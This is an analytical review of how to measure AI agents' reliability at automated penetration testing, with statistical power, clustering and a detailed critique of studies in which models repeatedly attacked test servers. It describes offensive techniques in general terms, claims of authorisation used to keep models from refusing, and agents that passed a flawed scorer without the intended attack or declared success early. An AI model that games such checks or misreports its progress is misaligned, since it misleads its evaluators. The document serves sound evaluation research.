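| 0.2 (small) | 50% and 40% | 95% and 90% | 392 |

These figures rest on an approximation, and Fisher's exact test needs somewhat more runs. Testing whether a new prompt raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 50% therefore takes nearly 800 runs in total. With ten runs of each prompt, the evaluator would learn almost nothing about a change of that size.

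### Are 30 runs enough?

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, saying that 30 runs per agent give about 80% power to detect a difference in success rates with a Cohen's h of 0.8. The power is actually higher, about 87%. But one of the two examples of such a difference, 50% against 19%, has an h of only 0.67. Thirty runs per agent detect that difference about 74% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 36. The other example, 75% against 35%, has an h of 0.83, which is close to the stated 0.8.

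With 30 runs per agent, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is a Cohen's h of about 0.72, such as success rates of 50% and 17%. Thirty runs is therefore a reasonable minimum for telling a good attacking agent from a poor one on a single target, but too few to compare two similar agents. It is also too few to show that a model is harmless, since 30 failures out of 30 are still compatible with a success rate of 11%. Erdem acknowledges that 30 runs are not enough to detect medium differences and suggests about 100. With 100 runs per agent, a test detects an h of 0.5 about 94% of the time.

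Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of random inputs to make it crash, and two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can find different bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one, including too few repeated runs and no statistical tests. In their own experiments, they ran each configuration 30 times. Arcuri and Briand had similarly found in 2011 that most of the papers they reviewed on randomised algorithms in software engineering did not properly account for chance. They treated 30 as a rule of thumb from fields where each observation is expensive, and urged software researchers to collect many more when extra runs needed only computing time.

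Each run of an AI agent costs model fees as well as computing time. Erdem puts the cost of a run on a simple target at about that of an earlier system, which was $0.30 to $0.60. At that price, 100 runs cost $30 to $60, so cost is little reason to stop at five. But Conde and colleagues, who want agents tested on many realistic targets, argue that many repeats are often unaffordable.

For such cases, they recommend reporting both a significance test and a measure of the size of the difference. They choose Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows one agent's results to vary more than the other's. For size, they use Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Both suit scores such as the number of flaws found per run. Fisher's test and Cohen's h are better suited to yes-or-no results.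 Welch's test can't be calculated if one agent always succeeds and the other always fails, because neither set of results has any spread and the standard error is therefore zero.

They also warn that a non-significant result does not prove that two agents are equal, since the test may have been too small. This applies even to fairly large tests. If two agents each succeed in 50 of 100 runs, their true rates could still differ by about 14 points in either direction.

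They are too optimistic in claiming that Cohen's d can show whether a change matters in practice even when an experiment is underpowered. With five runs per agent, a d of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.1, so the change could have made performance worse or improved it enormously. An effect size is useful here only if it is reported with its interval.

### Correcting for many comparisons

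The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. With 37 independent comparisons between agents that do not differ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 85%. Erdem made 37 comparisons and corrected for this with Holm's method. In this method, the researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/37, the next with 0.05/36 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. One difference between two models, 61% against 79%, had a p-value of 0.009 before the correction and 0.052 after, so Erdem treated it as not significant.

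The result of a correction depends on which comparisons are included. Erdem corrected for the 37 shown in the paper's tables, but the accompanying data contain 66, from six pairs of models and 11 measures. Including all 66 would have made the significance threshold stricter. It is safest to list the comparisons before the test begins and to keep the list short, because corrections reduce statistical power. Under the strictest threshold in Holm's method for 37 comparisons, detecting an h of 0.8 takes just over 50 runs per agent instead of 25.

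### Ten runs on ten targets

Evaluators who want to know how an agent performs across many targets might run it ten times on each of ten targets. The 100 results contain less information than 100 independent results would, because runs on the same target tend to have the same outcome. The agent may succeed in all ten runs against an easy server and fail in all ten against a well-defended one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic, gives a formula for the standard error of a model's average score when it answers each test question several times. The formula applies directly to an agent that attacks each target several times. With n targets and K runs on each, the standard error of the average success rate is √((V + W/K)/n), where V is the variance of the true success rates across targets and W is the average variance between runs on the same target. More runs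 per target reduce only the W/K term.

In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Applied to penetration tests, those values give the following errors:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, one run each | 100 | 5 points |
| 10 targets, ten runs each | 100 | 10 points |
| 10 targets, unlimited runs each | Unlimited | 9 points |

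Ten runs on each of ten targets measure the success rate only as precisely as one run on each of 25 targets. An evaluator who treated the 100 results as independent would report an error of 5 percentage points, when the correct figure is 10.

This assumes that the ten targets are a sample and that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about others like them. If a company only wants to know how the agent performs on its own ten servers, the choice of servers adds no uncertainty, so V drops out and the standard error is about 4 points. Both figures can be correct for the same data, so evaluators have to state which population their result describes. For a single fixed target, the binomial calculation is enough.

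### Allowing for clusters

The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate a success rate for each target and treat those ten rates as the data. When the number of runs differs between targets, clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, also allow for it. They add a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On one reading test in which many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does clustered and paired calculations.

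Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups, however, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations they were too small when there was little data. A hierarchical model did better. It assumes that each target has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the data. Of the methods tested, only this one gave intervals of the right width at every sample size, but the simulated data came from the same model, which again favours it.

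*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026, Florida State University) found that ordinary 95% intervals can be too narrow when test problems are related. It used a set of school maths problems in which many problems share a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

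Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. In the example of ten runs on each of ten targets, ρ is 1/3, so the design effect is 4. The variance of the estimated success rate is therefore four times what it would be for independent results, and the standard error is twice as large.

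An evaluator with only a few targets cannot estimate ρ well from those targets alone. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the test itself, the intervals for the ten-template case still covered the true score only 85% of the time. Taking ρ from a separate pilot raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with grouped problems. The same correction was not enough for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For a set of software repair tasks, published results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two software projects.

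ρ ranged from about 0.74 for the maths templates to about 0.04 for the repair tasks, which were grouped by software project, so a value from one field can't be assumed to hold in another. Penetration testers could estimate ρ for their own field if researchers published the result of every run on every target, instead of one average for the whole set.

### More targets or more repeats

With a fixed budget, testing an agent on new targets improves an estimate of its average success rate across a wide class of targets more than repeating runs on the same ones. Measuring how reliably it breaks into one particular server requires repeated runs against that server.

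In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used new targets instead of repeating runs on the same ones. They built 1,148 simulated networks and ran each of four models once on each network in each condition. The networks came from 287 chains of vulnerabilities, each set up at four network sizes, and the team correctly treated the chains as the independent units. They acknowledge that with a single run per condition, they could not measure how much results vary between runs on the same network.

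They also say that their data do not establish the order of neighbouring models. The gaps were 14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points, each with a margin of error of 16 points. That margin is a worst-case bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. An ordinary interval for 287 chains would have a margin of at most about 12 points, even if the differences between models varied as much as is mathematically possible. On that basis, the 14.5-point and 12.7-point gaps are probably real, and only the 5-point gap remains in doubt.

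Running each combination of model and target only once is a bigger problem when there are few targets. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho ran four models once each on two simulated systems, a business website and a water-treatment plant, and scored how safely they behaved. Ho attributed 75% of the variance to differences between models, 3% to differences between systems and 22% to the interaction, meaning that some models did relatively better on one system than on the other. But with one run per combination, a real interaction can't be distinguished from chance variation between runs. Claude Haiku's availability score was only 0.17 on the water plant, and a second run might have given a similar score or a perfect one. Two runs per combination would have let Ho begin to separate the two explanations, although eight combinations are too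 few for precise percentages.

When two agents attack the same targets, the evaluator should compare them target by target, so that any difficulty they share cancels out. If each agent's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance that comes from differences between targets, according to Miller's formula. The guide's worked example gives the reduction as a third, which is an arithmetic slip. On these assumptions, a test with 20 shared targets and one run per agent on each could detect a difference of about 40 points with 80% power. Ten runs on each would lower this to 21 points, and unlimited runs only to 18. Beyond about ten runs per target, the money is better spent on more targets.

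Lowering the temperature does not replace repeated runs. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it favours, so every rate becomes 0% or 100%. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it.

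### What a report should state

A reader can check most of these points only if the report supplies the raw material. Erdem adds a recommendation from experience, having at first mistaken server errors for refusals by the model: logs should record the provider's failures separately from the agent's. A report on repeated runs should state:

- the configuration, including the dated model version, temperature, prompt, harness, limits on each run, and how the target and the attacking machine were reset
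- what counted as success and who or what verified it
- how many runs the evaluator planned, started, excluded and counted, with the reason for each exclusion
- successes and runs as whole numbers for each target, with a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it
- the order and start time of the runs, and the result of a check for drift
- for comparisons, the size of the difference with its interval, the test used, and how many comparisons the researchers made
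- for several targets, whether the result describes only those targets or others like them

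## What happened when four models each attacked the same server 100 times?

In a study published in May 2026, Erdem had four models each attack the same server 100 times, enough to measure each model's success rate to within about 10 percentage points. For three models, the results mainly reflect the agent's behavior. For the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, every failed run contained an error from the model's provider, which Erdem at first mistook for a refusal to attack.

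### The server and the agents

The target was a rented server with three services, each with one planted weakness. The web shop, Juice Shop, had a search function open to database injection. The remote login service had an account with an easily guessed password. The file server let anyone in and held a file of passwords.

Erdem counted the shop as exploited once an attack tool reported the vulnerable input, and the login service once a password-guessing tool reported a valid login. The file server counted once the agent's listing of its contents showed the password file, whether or not the agent opened it. The server ignored pings. A port scanner normally pings a machine first and reports it as switched off if it gets no answer, so the agent had to tell the scanner to skip that check.

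The prompt described the agent as an AI carrying out an authorised security assessment. It named the tools to use and listed the phases in order: reconnaissance, web shop, remote login, a look around the compromised machine, file server, completion. The agents didn't have to work out which services to attack or which tools to use, so the results measure how reliably they carried out a given plan against simple weaknesses, an easier task than most real penetration tests.

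Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ran on their providers' servers. The fourth model, qwen2.5-coder:14b, is a small open model for programming that Erdem ran locally. The runs took place between 26 and 29 March 2026, and each had a limit of 25 steps.

Erdem calls the three commercial models "frontier" models, but Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini are small, cheap ones, and Anthropic had already released a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6. All the major providers have released much stronger models since. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists 15 June 2026 as Sonnet 4's retirement date, so nobody can now repeat the Claude runs through Anthropic's own service. Erdem published all 400 logs and the harness, so others can still recheck the counts.

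### How often each agent succeeded

The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100, with the 95% Wilson interval in brackets.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | qwen2.5-coder:14b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited all three services | 61 (51–70) | 85 (77–91) | 56 (46–65) | 25 (18–34) |
| Web shop | 69 (59–77) | 92 (85–96) | 69 (59–77) | 44 (35–54) |
| Remote login | 63 (53–72) | 92 (85–96) | 83 (74–89) | 42 (33–52) |
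| File server: listed the password file | 61 (51–70) | 85 (77–91) | 98 (93–99) | 79 (70–86) |
| File server: copied the file | 60 (50–69) | 32 (24–42) | 70 (60–78) | 77 (68–84) |
| File server: read the passwords | 26 (18–35) | 2 (1–7) | 52 (42–62) | 60 (50–69) |

Even with a simple target and a list of phases to follow, no agent exploited all three services in every run. GPT-4o-mini did so in about half of its runs. On the outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, it scores 0.01, compared with 0.49 for Gemini. Qwen scores 0.25, higher than GPT-4o-mini, because it failed more predictably.

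The ranking also depends on what counts as exploiting the file server. Gemini has the most complete successes, but it read the passwords in only two runs. If exploiting the server had required reading them, Gemini would have had at most two complete successes, and GPT-4o-mini could have had up to 52. The looser criterion is reasonable for a test report, since the owner should close an open file server whether or not anyone has read the files. The stricter one is more informative for judging how much damage an agent would do.

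### Why runs fell short

Erdem sorted the unsuccessful runs by how they ended.

| How the run ended | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o-mini | qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider errors | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent quit within three steps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent declared the attack complete too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Step limit | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |

Gemini exited early eight times, each time because the scanner reported that the server seemed to be switched off and the agent did not scan again without the ping. In its other seven failures, Gemini exploited the shop and the login service but ran out of steps before exploiting the file server. Whenever it got past the misleading scan, it exploited at least two of the three services.

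Erdem attributes Gemini's high success rate to "perfect self-correction", because it issued a new command after nearly every error. But the measure counts almost only timeouts and blocked commands as errors, so giving up after a misleading scan doesn't lower the score. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.97, close to Gemini's 1.0, but had far fewer complete successes.

Qwen usually stopped too soon. At least 33 of the 52 runs that ended prematurely had already exploited two services, since only 18 qwen runs exploited exactly one. This doesn't fit well with Erdem's description of the typical case, in which the agent gets into the file server and then declares the attack complete without trying the other two services.

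GPT-4o-mini was the most persistent model, using all 25 available steps in 72 of its 100 runs. In 49 of those runs it had exploited all three services and kept exploring, and in the other 23 it ran out of steps before exploiting all three. A higher limit could therefore have raised its complete successes from 56 to 79 at most, because it stopped on its own in its other 21 failures. The same reasoning gives Gemini a maximum of 92. Part of the gap between the two models may come from the step limit.

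Early stopping looks like the easiest of these failures to prevent. A harness could keep the agent running until it has tried every service its scan found. Many of the 73 runs in which qwen or GPT-4o-mini stopped too early might then have succeeded, although Erdem did not test this.

### The withdrawn refusal rate

In an early draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused to continue in 42% of its runs, apparently at random. A later audit of the logs found that Claude had not refused once. The mistake arose as follows:

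1. Anthropic's servers were overloaded and returned an error message instead of a reply from the model.
2. The harness resent a request only if the error concerned the limit on how many requests a customer may send. It recorded other errors, including overload, as refusals.
3. During the first two steps of a run, it answered each supposed refusal with a message stressing that the test was authorised.
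4. From the third step on, it ended the run.

Of the 1,135 requests sent to Claude, 91 (8%) returned an overload error. These errors occurred in 42 of the 100 runs, hence the 42% figure. In 39 of those 42 runs, the agent did not exploit all three services. Most of those 39 ended after about three steps, before the agent had attacked anything.

An overloaded server is usually still overloaded a few seconds later, which is why 88% of the supposed refusals were immediately followed by another. The draft also misread this pattern as a "refusal trap".

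Strong evidence supports the correction. All 91 log entries contain the same error text. The errors came back in half a second on average, while genuine replies took 2.2 to 5 seconds, so the servers probably rejected the requests before the model processed them. In one run, Claude had already scanned and attacked the target for four steps under the same prompt when the error arrived.

It is less clear what overloaded the servers. Erdem points to a surge in demand after internal Anthropic documents about an unreleased model leaked, together with tighter usage limits at peak times. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes an incident on 26 and 27 March to a networking fault. It covers Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but doesn't mention Sonnet 4. Anthropic opened its investigation about three hours after the Claude runs began, which roughly matches when their success fell. But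 Erdem's runs were free of errors again about three and a half hours before Anthropic announced that it had fixed the main problem. The errors in Erdem's runs and the incident Anthropic reported may therefore have been separate faults, though in either case the cause was outside the model.

### Claude's success rate without the errors

The paper's counts allow a fairer estimate for Claude. The overload errors hit 42 runs, and the agent fully succeeded in three of those. Since it succeeded in 61 runs altogether, it must have exploited all three services in each of the 58 runs without an error. The Wilson interval for 58 successes in 58 runs is 94% to 100%.

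The 61% figure is lower than Claude's own success rate by roughly the share of runs that the outage spoiled, because it includes those runs and counts 39 of them as failures. Erdem argues that the errors do not bias the figure because they were external and unrelated to the model's behaviour, but that would be a good reason to exclude the affected runs. Erdem also treats 61 as the number of usable Claude runs when calculating precision, although it is the number of successes.

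The partial outage of Claude's service undermines Erdem's conclusion that Gemini is the most reliable choice for automated testing, because Gemini's service was working. In error-free runs, Claude succeeded 58 out of 58 times and Gemini 85 out of 100 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001).

The evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value suggests, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known and the two models ran under different settings. Leaving out the affected runs may also favour Claude slightly, because it disproportionately removes long runs, which may be less successful. The effect is probably small, since most of the affected runs ended within the first few steps. The data support the conclusion that Claude was at least as reliable as Gemini on this server when Claude's provider was working.

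For a company that rents the model, an outage is a failure, and 61% is what Erdem's harness achieved with Claude that night. But the harness could have prevented much of the loss by waiting more than a few seconds and then retrying, since one error was usually followed immediately by another.

### Claude's runs were not independent

Errors from the provider outage also explain the entire drop in Claude's rate of successful database injection, from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50. Claude failed to exploit the web shop in 31 runs, 8 in the first half and 23 in the second. Provider errors cut all 31 short, and Claude exploited nothing else in them either. It succeeded in every error-free run.

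The binomial calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that runs are independent. Neither assumption held for Claude, because its chance of success fell during the night and its failures came in clusters. If the rate had stayed constant, a difference this large between the two halves would have a probability of 0.002 under Fisher's test. Erdem found no significant trend for the other three models. When the service works, Claude's rate of complete success should be far above the measured interval of 51% to 70%, and in a worse outage it could be close to zero.

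### Differences in settings

The models also ran at different temperatures, Claude at 1.0 and the others at 0.3. Erdem therefore excludes Claude when comparing how much routes varied, but includes it when comparing success rates, which temperature can also affect. Repeating the comparison at matched temperatures has become harder. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept only the default temperature, and the October 2026 version of its API removed the setting for every model.

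Qwen had its whole conversation available, while the three commercial models had only the opening messages and about the last five exchanges. This difference is unlikely to explain why qwen came last, because more memory should help an agent use what it found earlier. It may still have affected how qwen worked, and some small models handle long conversations badly.

The harness's instructions to move on probably raised every model's success rate, but not necessarily by the same amount, since an agent that tends to get stuck benefits most.

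Claude and qwen attacked one copy of the server, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another. Erdem built both copies from the same scripts, so differences between them are a minor concern. A bigger concern is that qwen started after Claude had already attacked the same copy 100 times, and GPT-4o-mini started after Gemini had done the same. The database injection tool still had saved results from those earlier runs. Erdem counts the shop as exploited when the tool reports a vulnerable input, so some successes may be old discoveries that the tool repeated. That would raise the success rate for the web shop and make runs look more alike than they would against a fresh target.

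The comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini is the least affected by these problems. Both models ran at temperature 0.3 with the same limited memory, on the same copy of the server, and neither had provider errors. Out of 100 runs each, Gemini exploited all three services in 29 more runs than GPT-4o-mini, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 41. The two models therefore very likely differ in how often they complete this task within 25 steps, though a higher step limit might narrow the gap.

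A later study, *ATOBench* (2026), controlled the conditions more tightly. Five models attacked identical copies of Juice Shop in 450 runs, all with the same harness version and reasoning-effort setting. The researchers recorded the model, prompt, tools and settings for every run, which would make a fault like Erdem's missing temperature setting much easier to spot.

### How much the routes varied

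The agents labelled each of their own steps with a phase, and Erdem compared runs by their sequences of labels. Two runs share a route only if their whole sequences match, so one extra scan makes a different route.

| Measure | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o-mini | qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phase sequences in 100 runs | 28 | 48 | 98 | 69 |
| Average number of steps | 11.4 | 16.2 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
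| Usual first target after scanning | Web shop (67% of runs) | Web shop (90%) | File server (82%) | File server (63%) |
| Average step of first exploit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Runs that reused a found password | 0 | 0 | 49 | 57 |

GPT-4o-mini followed 98 distinct sequences in 100 runs. Erdem says that only two runs shared a sequence, but 98 distinct sequences means that three or four did. Its 56 complete successes each took a different route.

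Some of this variety comes from the length of the runs, since longer sequences have more places to differ. GPT-4o-mini's runs were about 50% longer than Gemini's. To check whether the step limit had inflated the count, Erdem looked only at successful runs and found that these were all distinct too. But 49 of the 56 successful runs also continued to the step limit, so the check doesn't remove the effect of length. Comparing only the first ten steps of each run would have been a better test.

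Qwen's runs were shorter than Gemini's, so length can't explain why qwen had more distinct sequences. The higher count may partly reflect qwen's unstable outcomes, because its runs stopped at many different points and each stopping point produces a different sequence.

Erdem also used entropy to measure how varied the commands were. Entropy is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more options. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.92, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 60 commands, and Gemini scored 4.57, equivalent to about 24. At the fourth step, GPT-4o-mini's choices across runs were already as varied as an even choice among seven options, and by the sixth step this had risen to about 24.

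Claude's successful runs, by contrast, were nearly identical for the first nine steps, which is surprising for the model with the highest temperature. They diverged sharply around step 13, once the agent had broken in and was deciding what to do next. Erdem sets aside Claude's count of 28 distinct sequences because a high temperature tends to inflate variety, but if it did so here, the count at a temperature of 0.3 would have been even lower. The outage is a more serious problem because nearly all of the 32 runs it affected most followed the same short sequence, which lowers the count. Without those runs, Claude had at most 27 distinct sequences in 68 runs, which is still fairly few.

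The prompt put the web shop first, so each agent's first target shows how closely it followed the prompt. Gemini started with the web shop in 90% of runs. Claude did so in 67% of all its runs, including those that the outage ended before any attack, and in nearly all the runs that weren't cut short this way. GPT-4o-mini and qwen usually started with the file server instead, and Erdem doesn't try to explain why.

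### When the first exploit came

On average, each of the four agents made its first successful exploit between the fourth and sixth step. The timing hardly varied for Claude and Gemini, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 steps. Much of that regularity probably comes from the prompt, which instructed them to scan and then attack the web shop, and specified the tool to use.

GPT-4o-mini and qwen appear slower partly because of how Erdem defined an exploit. For agents that began with the file server, Erdem usually recorded an exploit only when they read the passwords, at about step 5 or 6. They had typically listed the password file by step 3, which is enough to count as exploiting the file server in the table of success rates. By that criterion, they were faster than Claude and Gemini.

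Erdem converts the four to six steps into 15 to 30 seconds and suggests that defenders would have about that long to react, but warns that the figure depends on the speed of the harness and the provider. Erdem also estimates that the saved tool results shortened the attack on the web shop by 5 to 30 seconds, so an agent attacking the shop for the first time could have taken twice as long.

### Why only two agents reused passwords

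The file server held a password that also worked for the remote login. Qwen found the password and tried it on the remote login in 57% of runs (95% interval 47% to 66%), and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49% (39% to 59%), although the prompt didn't suggest it. Claude and Gemini never did (0% to 4%). Trying a password from one service on another is an important skill in real attacks, so this looks like a major difference between the models.

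In the abstract, Erdem links the reuse to memory and says it appeared only in the agents that kept the most conversation history. This doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini, because the harness cut its history to about five exchanges, as it did for Claude and Gemini. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdem suggests that GPT-4o-mini's longer runs or its explicit reasoning about file contents may explain the difference.

The order of attack explains the pattern better, as Erdem also mentions. GPT-4o-mini and qwen usually started with the file server, so they often already had a password when they reached the login service. GPT-4o-mini had also found it within the last five exchanges. Claude and Gemini followed the prompt's order and got in by guessing the login password before they opened the file server, where they could have found the stored password.

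The zeros therefore don't show that Claude and Gemini can't reuse a password, because they had little occasion to. A fair test would put the password where every agent finds it before needing it, and give all the agents the same amount of memory. Making the login password too hard to guess would also help, because reusing the stored one would then be the only way in.

### What the absence of refusals shows

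After the correction, Erdem found no refusals in any of the 400 runs and calls this the study's central finding for AI safety. The study shows only that no refusal persisted after a prompt that claimed authorisation and one further message, in the first two steps, that repeated the claim. All 400 runs used the same prompt, although the harness includes two alternatives, and there was no comparison group without the claim.

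The harness may also have missed some refusals. It recorded a refusal only if the provider flagged it or the model labelled the step as refused, and the prompt didn't offer that label. If a model had written that it could not help, the harness would have recorded the phase as unknown and asked for a reply in the correct format. If every phase in a run was unknown, the program that managed the runs treated this as a provider failure, deleted the run and tried again up to three times. It would therefore have deleted any run in which the model refused in plain words throughout, before anyone read the logs.

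There may have been no such runs. Erdem examined the replies in the surviving logs and searched Claude's for typical refusal phrases, but found none. However, Erdem doesn't state how many runs the program deleted, so the refusal rate is uncertain.

Erdem interprets the result as evidence that models put helpfulness ahead of safety when a request looks professional. But the experiment had no comparison group without the claim of authorisation, so it can't show whether the claim made any difference. The models might have attacked the server anyway, and the claim could even have made refusals more likely.

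Research on defensive work offers some evidence for that possibility. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to chatbots while defending computer systems in a competition. All eight researchers work for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to remove those claims, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024 and answered single messages, so the result may not apply to agents, but it does show that claiming authorisation doesn't necessarily reduce refusals.

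Newer models also refuse more often in some tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports no refusals in 36 runs of Claude Opus 4, from the same generation as Sonnet 4, but four in 40 runs of Opus 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 6% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-5.4. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 24 of 96 runs and Opus 5 in 42 of 99, while two GPT models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 never refused. Refusals evidently depend on the model and the task, so Erdem's finding of no refusals can't be assumed to hold for current models.

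The refusals in *MobileCybench* came from a safety block by the provider and appear in the logs as "API Error". An evaluator who had learned from Erdem's correction to discard every run with a provider error would have made the opposite mistake and thrown out genuine refusals. A block didn't always end the run, since seven of the 42 affected runs with Opus 5 still triggered a vulnerability.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refusals more carefully. It treats a reply as a refusal if the model writes text without using a tool and the text matches a list of typical phrases, or if the provider signals that its content filter was triggered. On one of its two sets of tasks, it still counts refused runs as failures in the success rate and reports the share of refusals separately. Erdem's overload errors would not have counted as refusals under this definition, because they contained neither a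 typical phrase nor a filter signal. The list of phrases can still miss an unusual refusal or match a sentence that isn't one, so someone has to read at least a sample of the logs.

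## How consistent are other agents, from small open models to the strongest ones?

Erdem tested four fairly modest models on one simple server. Other researchers have repeated runs with small models on a local machine and with some of the strongest models of 2026, on targets ranging from a single web page to a whole company network. In many of these tests, the same agent's results are nearly identical from run to run on some targets but vary on others, so calling an agent consistent means little without naming the target.

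### An early ten-run test

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) built *AUTOPENBENCH* as a common test for penetration-testing agents. It has 33 targets, each with a hidden flag. Twenty-two resemble exercises from a security course, and 11 contain published vulnerabilities in real software. Their autonomous agent solved six of the first group and one of the second.

They also ran the agent ten times per task to see how much chance affected the results. It succeeded in all ten runs on a simple task but in only four on a harder one, and even the successful runs varied widely in how many steps they took. The 95% intervals for the two success rates, 72% to 100% and 17% to 69%, don't overlap, so the tasks probably differ in difficulty for this agent. With only one run, the harder task would have had about a 60% chance of being recorded as unsolved.

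### Six small models, 100 runs per task

*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) used far more runs, 4,800 in total. McGrath works for TrustedSec, a security consultancy that sells penetration tests. Each of six open models, running on a local server, attempted each of eight Juice Shop tasks 100 times. The tasks covered database injection, forged login tokens, restricted files, and access to other users' data or privileges, with two tasks of each type.

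The tasks were narrow. The agent received the address of the relevant page, a goal and, in some tasks, step-by-step instructions. It could send web requests and encode text, and it had five to ten turns. The harness searched the server's replies for text that should appear only after a successful attack.

| Model | Success rate over all eight tasks | Lowest rate on a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 98.5% | 90% |
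| Qwen3.5 | 97.5% | at least 80% |
| Devstral Small 2 (Mistral) | 95.6% | 69% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 92.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 86.5% | 37% |
| Qwen3 | 85.4% | 58% |

The overall rates average over large differences between tasks. Qwen3-Coder succeeded in 86.5% of runs overall, but 106 of its 108 failures came from two of the eight tasks. It succeeded in 37% of runs when downloading a restricted file and 57% when viewing another customer's basket. Its overall rate is therefore a poor predictor of its success on any single task. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 downloaded the restricted file in every run.

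McGrath says that a model either has learned the trick for reaching the restricted file or hasn't, and can't discover it by trial and error. If so, each model should succeed nearly always or nearly never. But Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3 succeeded 37% and 58% of the time, which suggests that they have some knowledge of the trick but don't always try it, or don't always apply it correctly within ten turns.

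Some of the variation may come from the target. McGrath's harness restarted Juice Shop only when it had crashed, so accounts created in one run were still there for the next. One task was to register a new user with administrator rights, and the shop may have rejected an email address that an earlier run had registered. Devstral and Nemotron did worst on this task. McGrath saved every reply from the server, so someone could check how many of these failures came from duplicate addresses.

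The high averages also depend on which tasks McGrath kept. The original plan had 30 tasks, and McGrath cut most of them because of faulty scoring, unsuitable tools or lack of time. Three of the discarded tasks required the agent to use database injection to extract data, not just to log in. Qwen3.5 failed all 256 attempts at them, though it nearly always managed the simpler login injection.

### Temperature 0.3 is not deterministic

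McGrath set the temperature to 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the models' output, although McGrath states that it makes the output deterministic. Only a temperature of zero removes the random draw. At 0.3, if a model rates two options at 60% and 40%, two runs would still choose differently about a third of the time.

The results also contradict the claim that the output was deterministic. Qwen3-Coder succeeded in 37 of 100 runs of the same task, but if the output were deterministic and the target stayed the same, every run would have ended the same way. McGrath chose 100 runs per task because smaller samples varied too much. The low temperature probably made the runs more alike, but McGrath didn't test other settings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

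### When a repeatable score is wrong

One discarded task shows that a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The agent had to forge a login token using algorithm confusion, an attack that makes the server check the token's signature by the wrong method. Nemotron passed 69 times, a success rate of 85%.

McGrath then decoded the tokens from every passing run and found that Nemotron had never used the intended attack. In 28 of the passes, it logged in by database injection and sent the administrator's genuine token back unchanged. In the other 41, it used a token without a valid signature, a different attack that already had its own task. The harness accepted both because it only checked whether the server's reply contained certain email addresses.

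No model used the intended attack in any of the 681 runs of this task, and none could have, because the agents had no tool for producing the required signature. McGrath confirmed that people could solve the tasks by hand, but the example solution for a closely related token task uses a Python script to make the signature, an option the agents did not have.

McGrath kept that related task, even though it has the same scoring flaw. The models passed it 98.5% of the time without carrying out the intended attack. Logging in as the administrator was probably enough to pass, because the server's reply to a successful login already includes the account's email address. McGrath says the models logged in and then reused the genuine token to request the list of users, but that takes two requests, and 98% of the passes came on the first turn.

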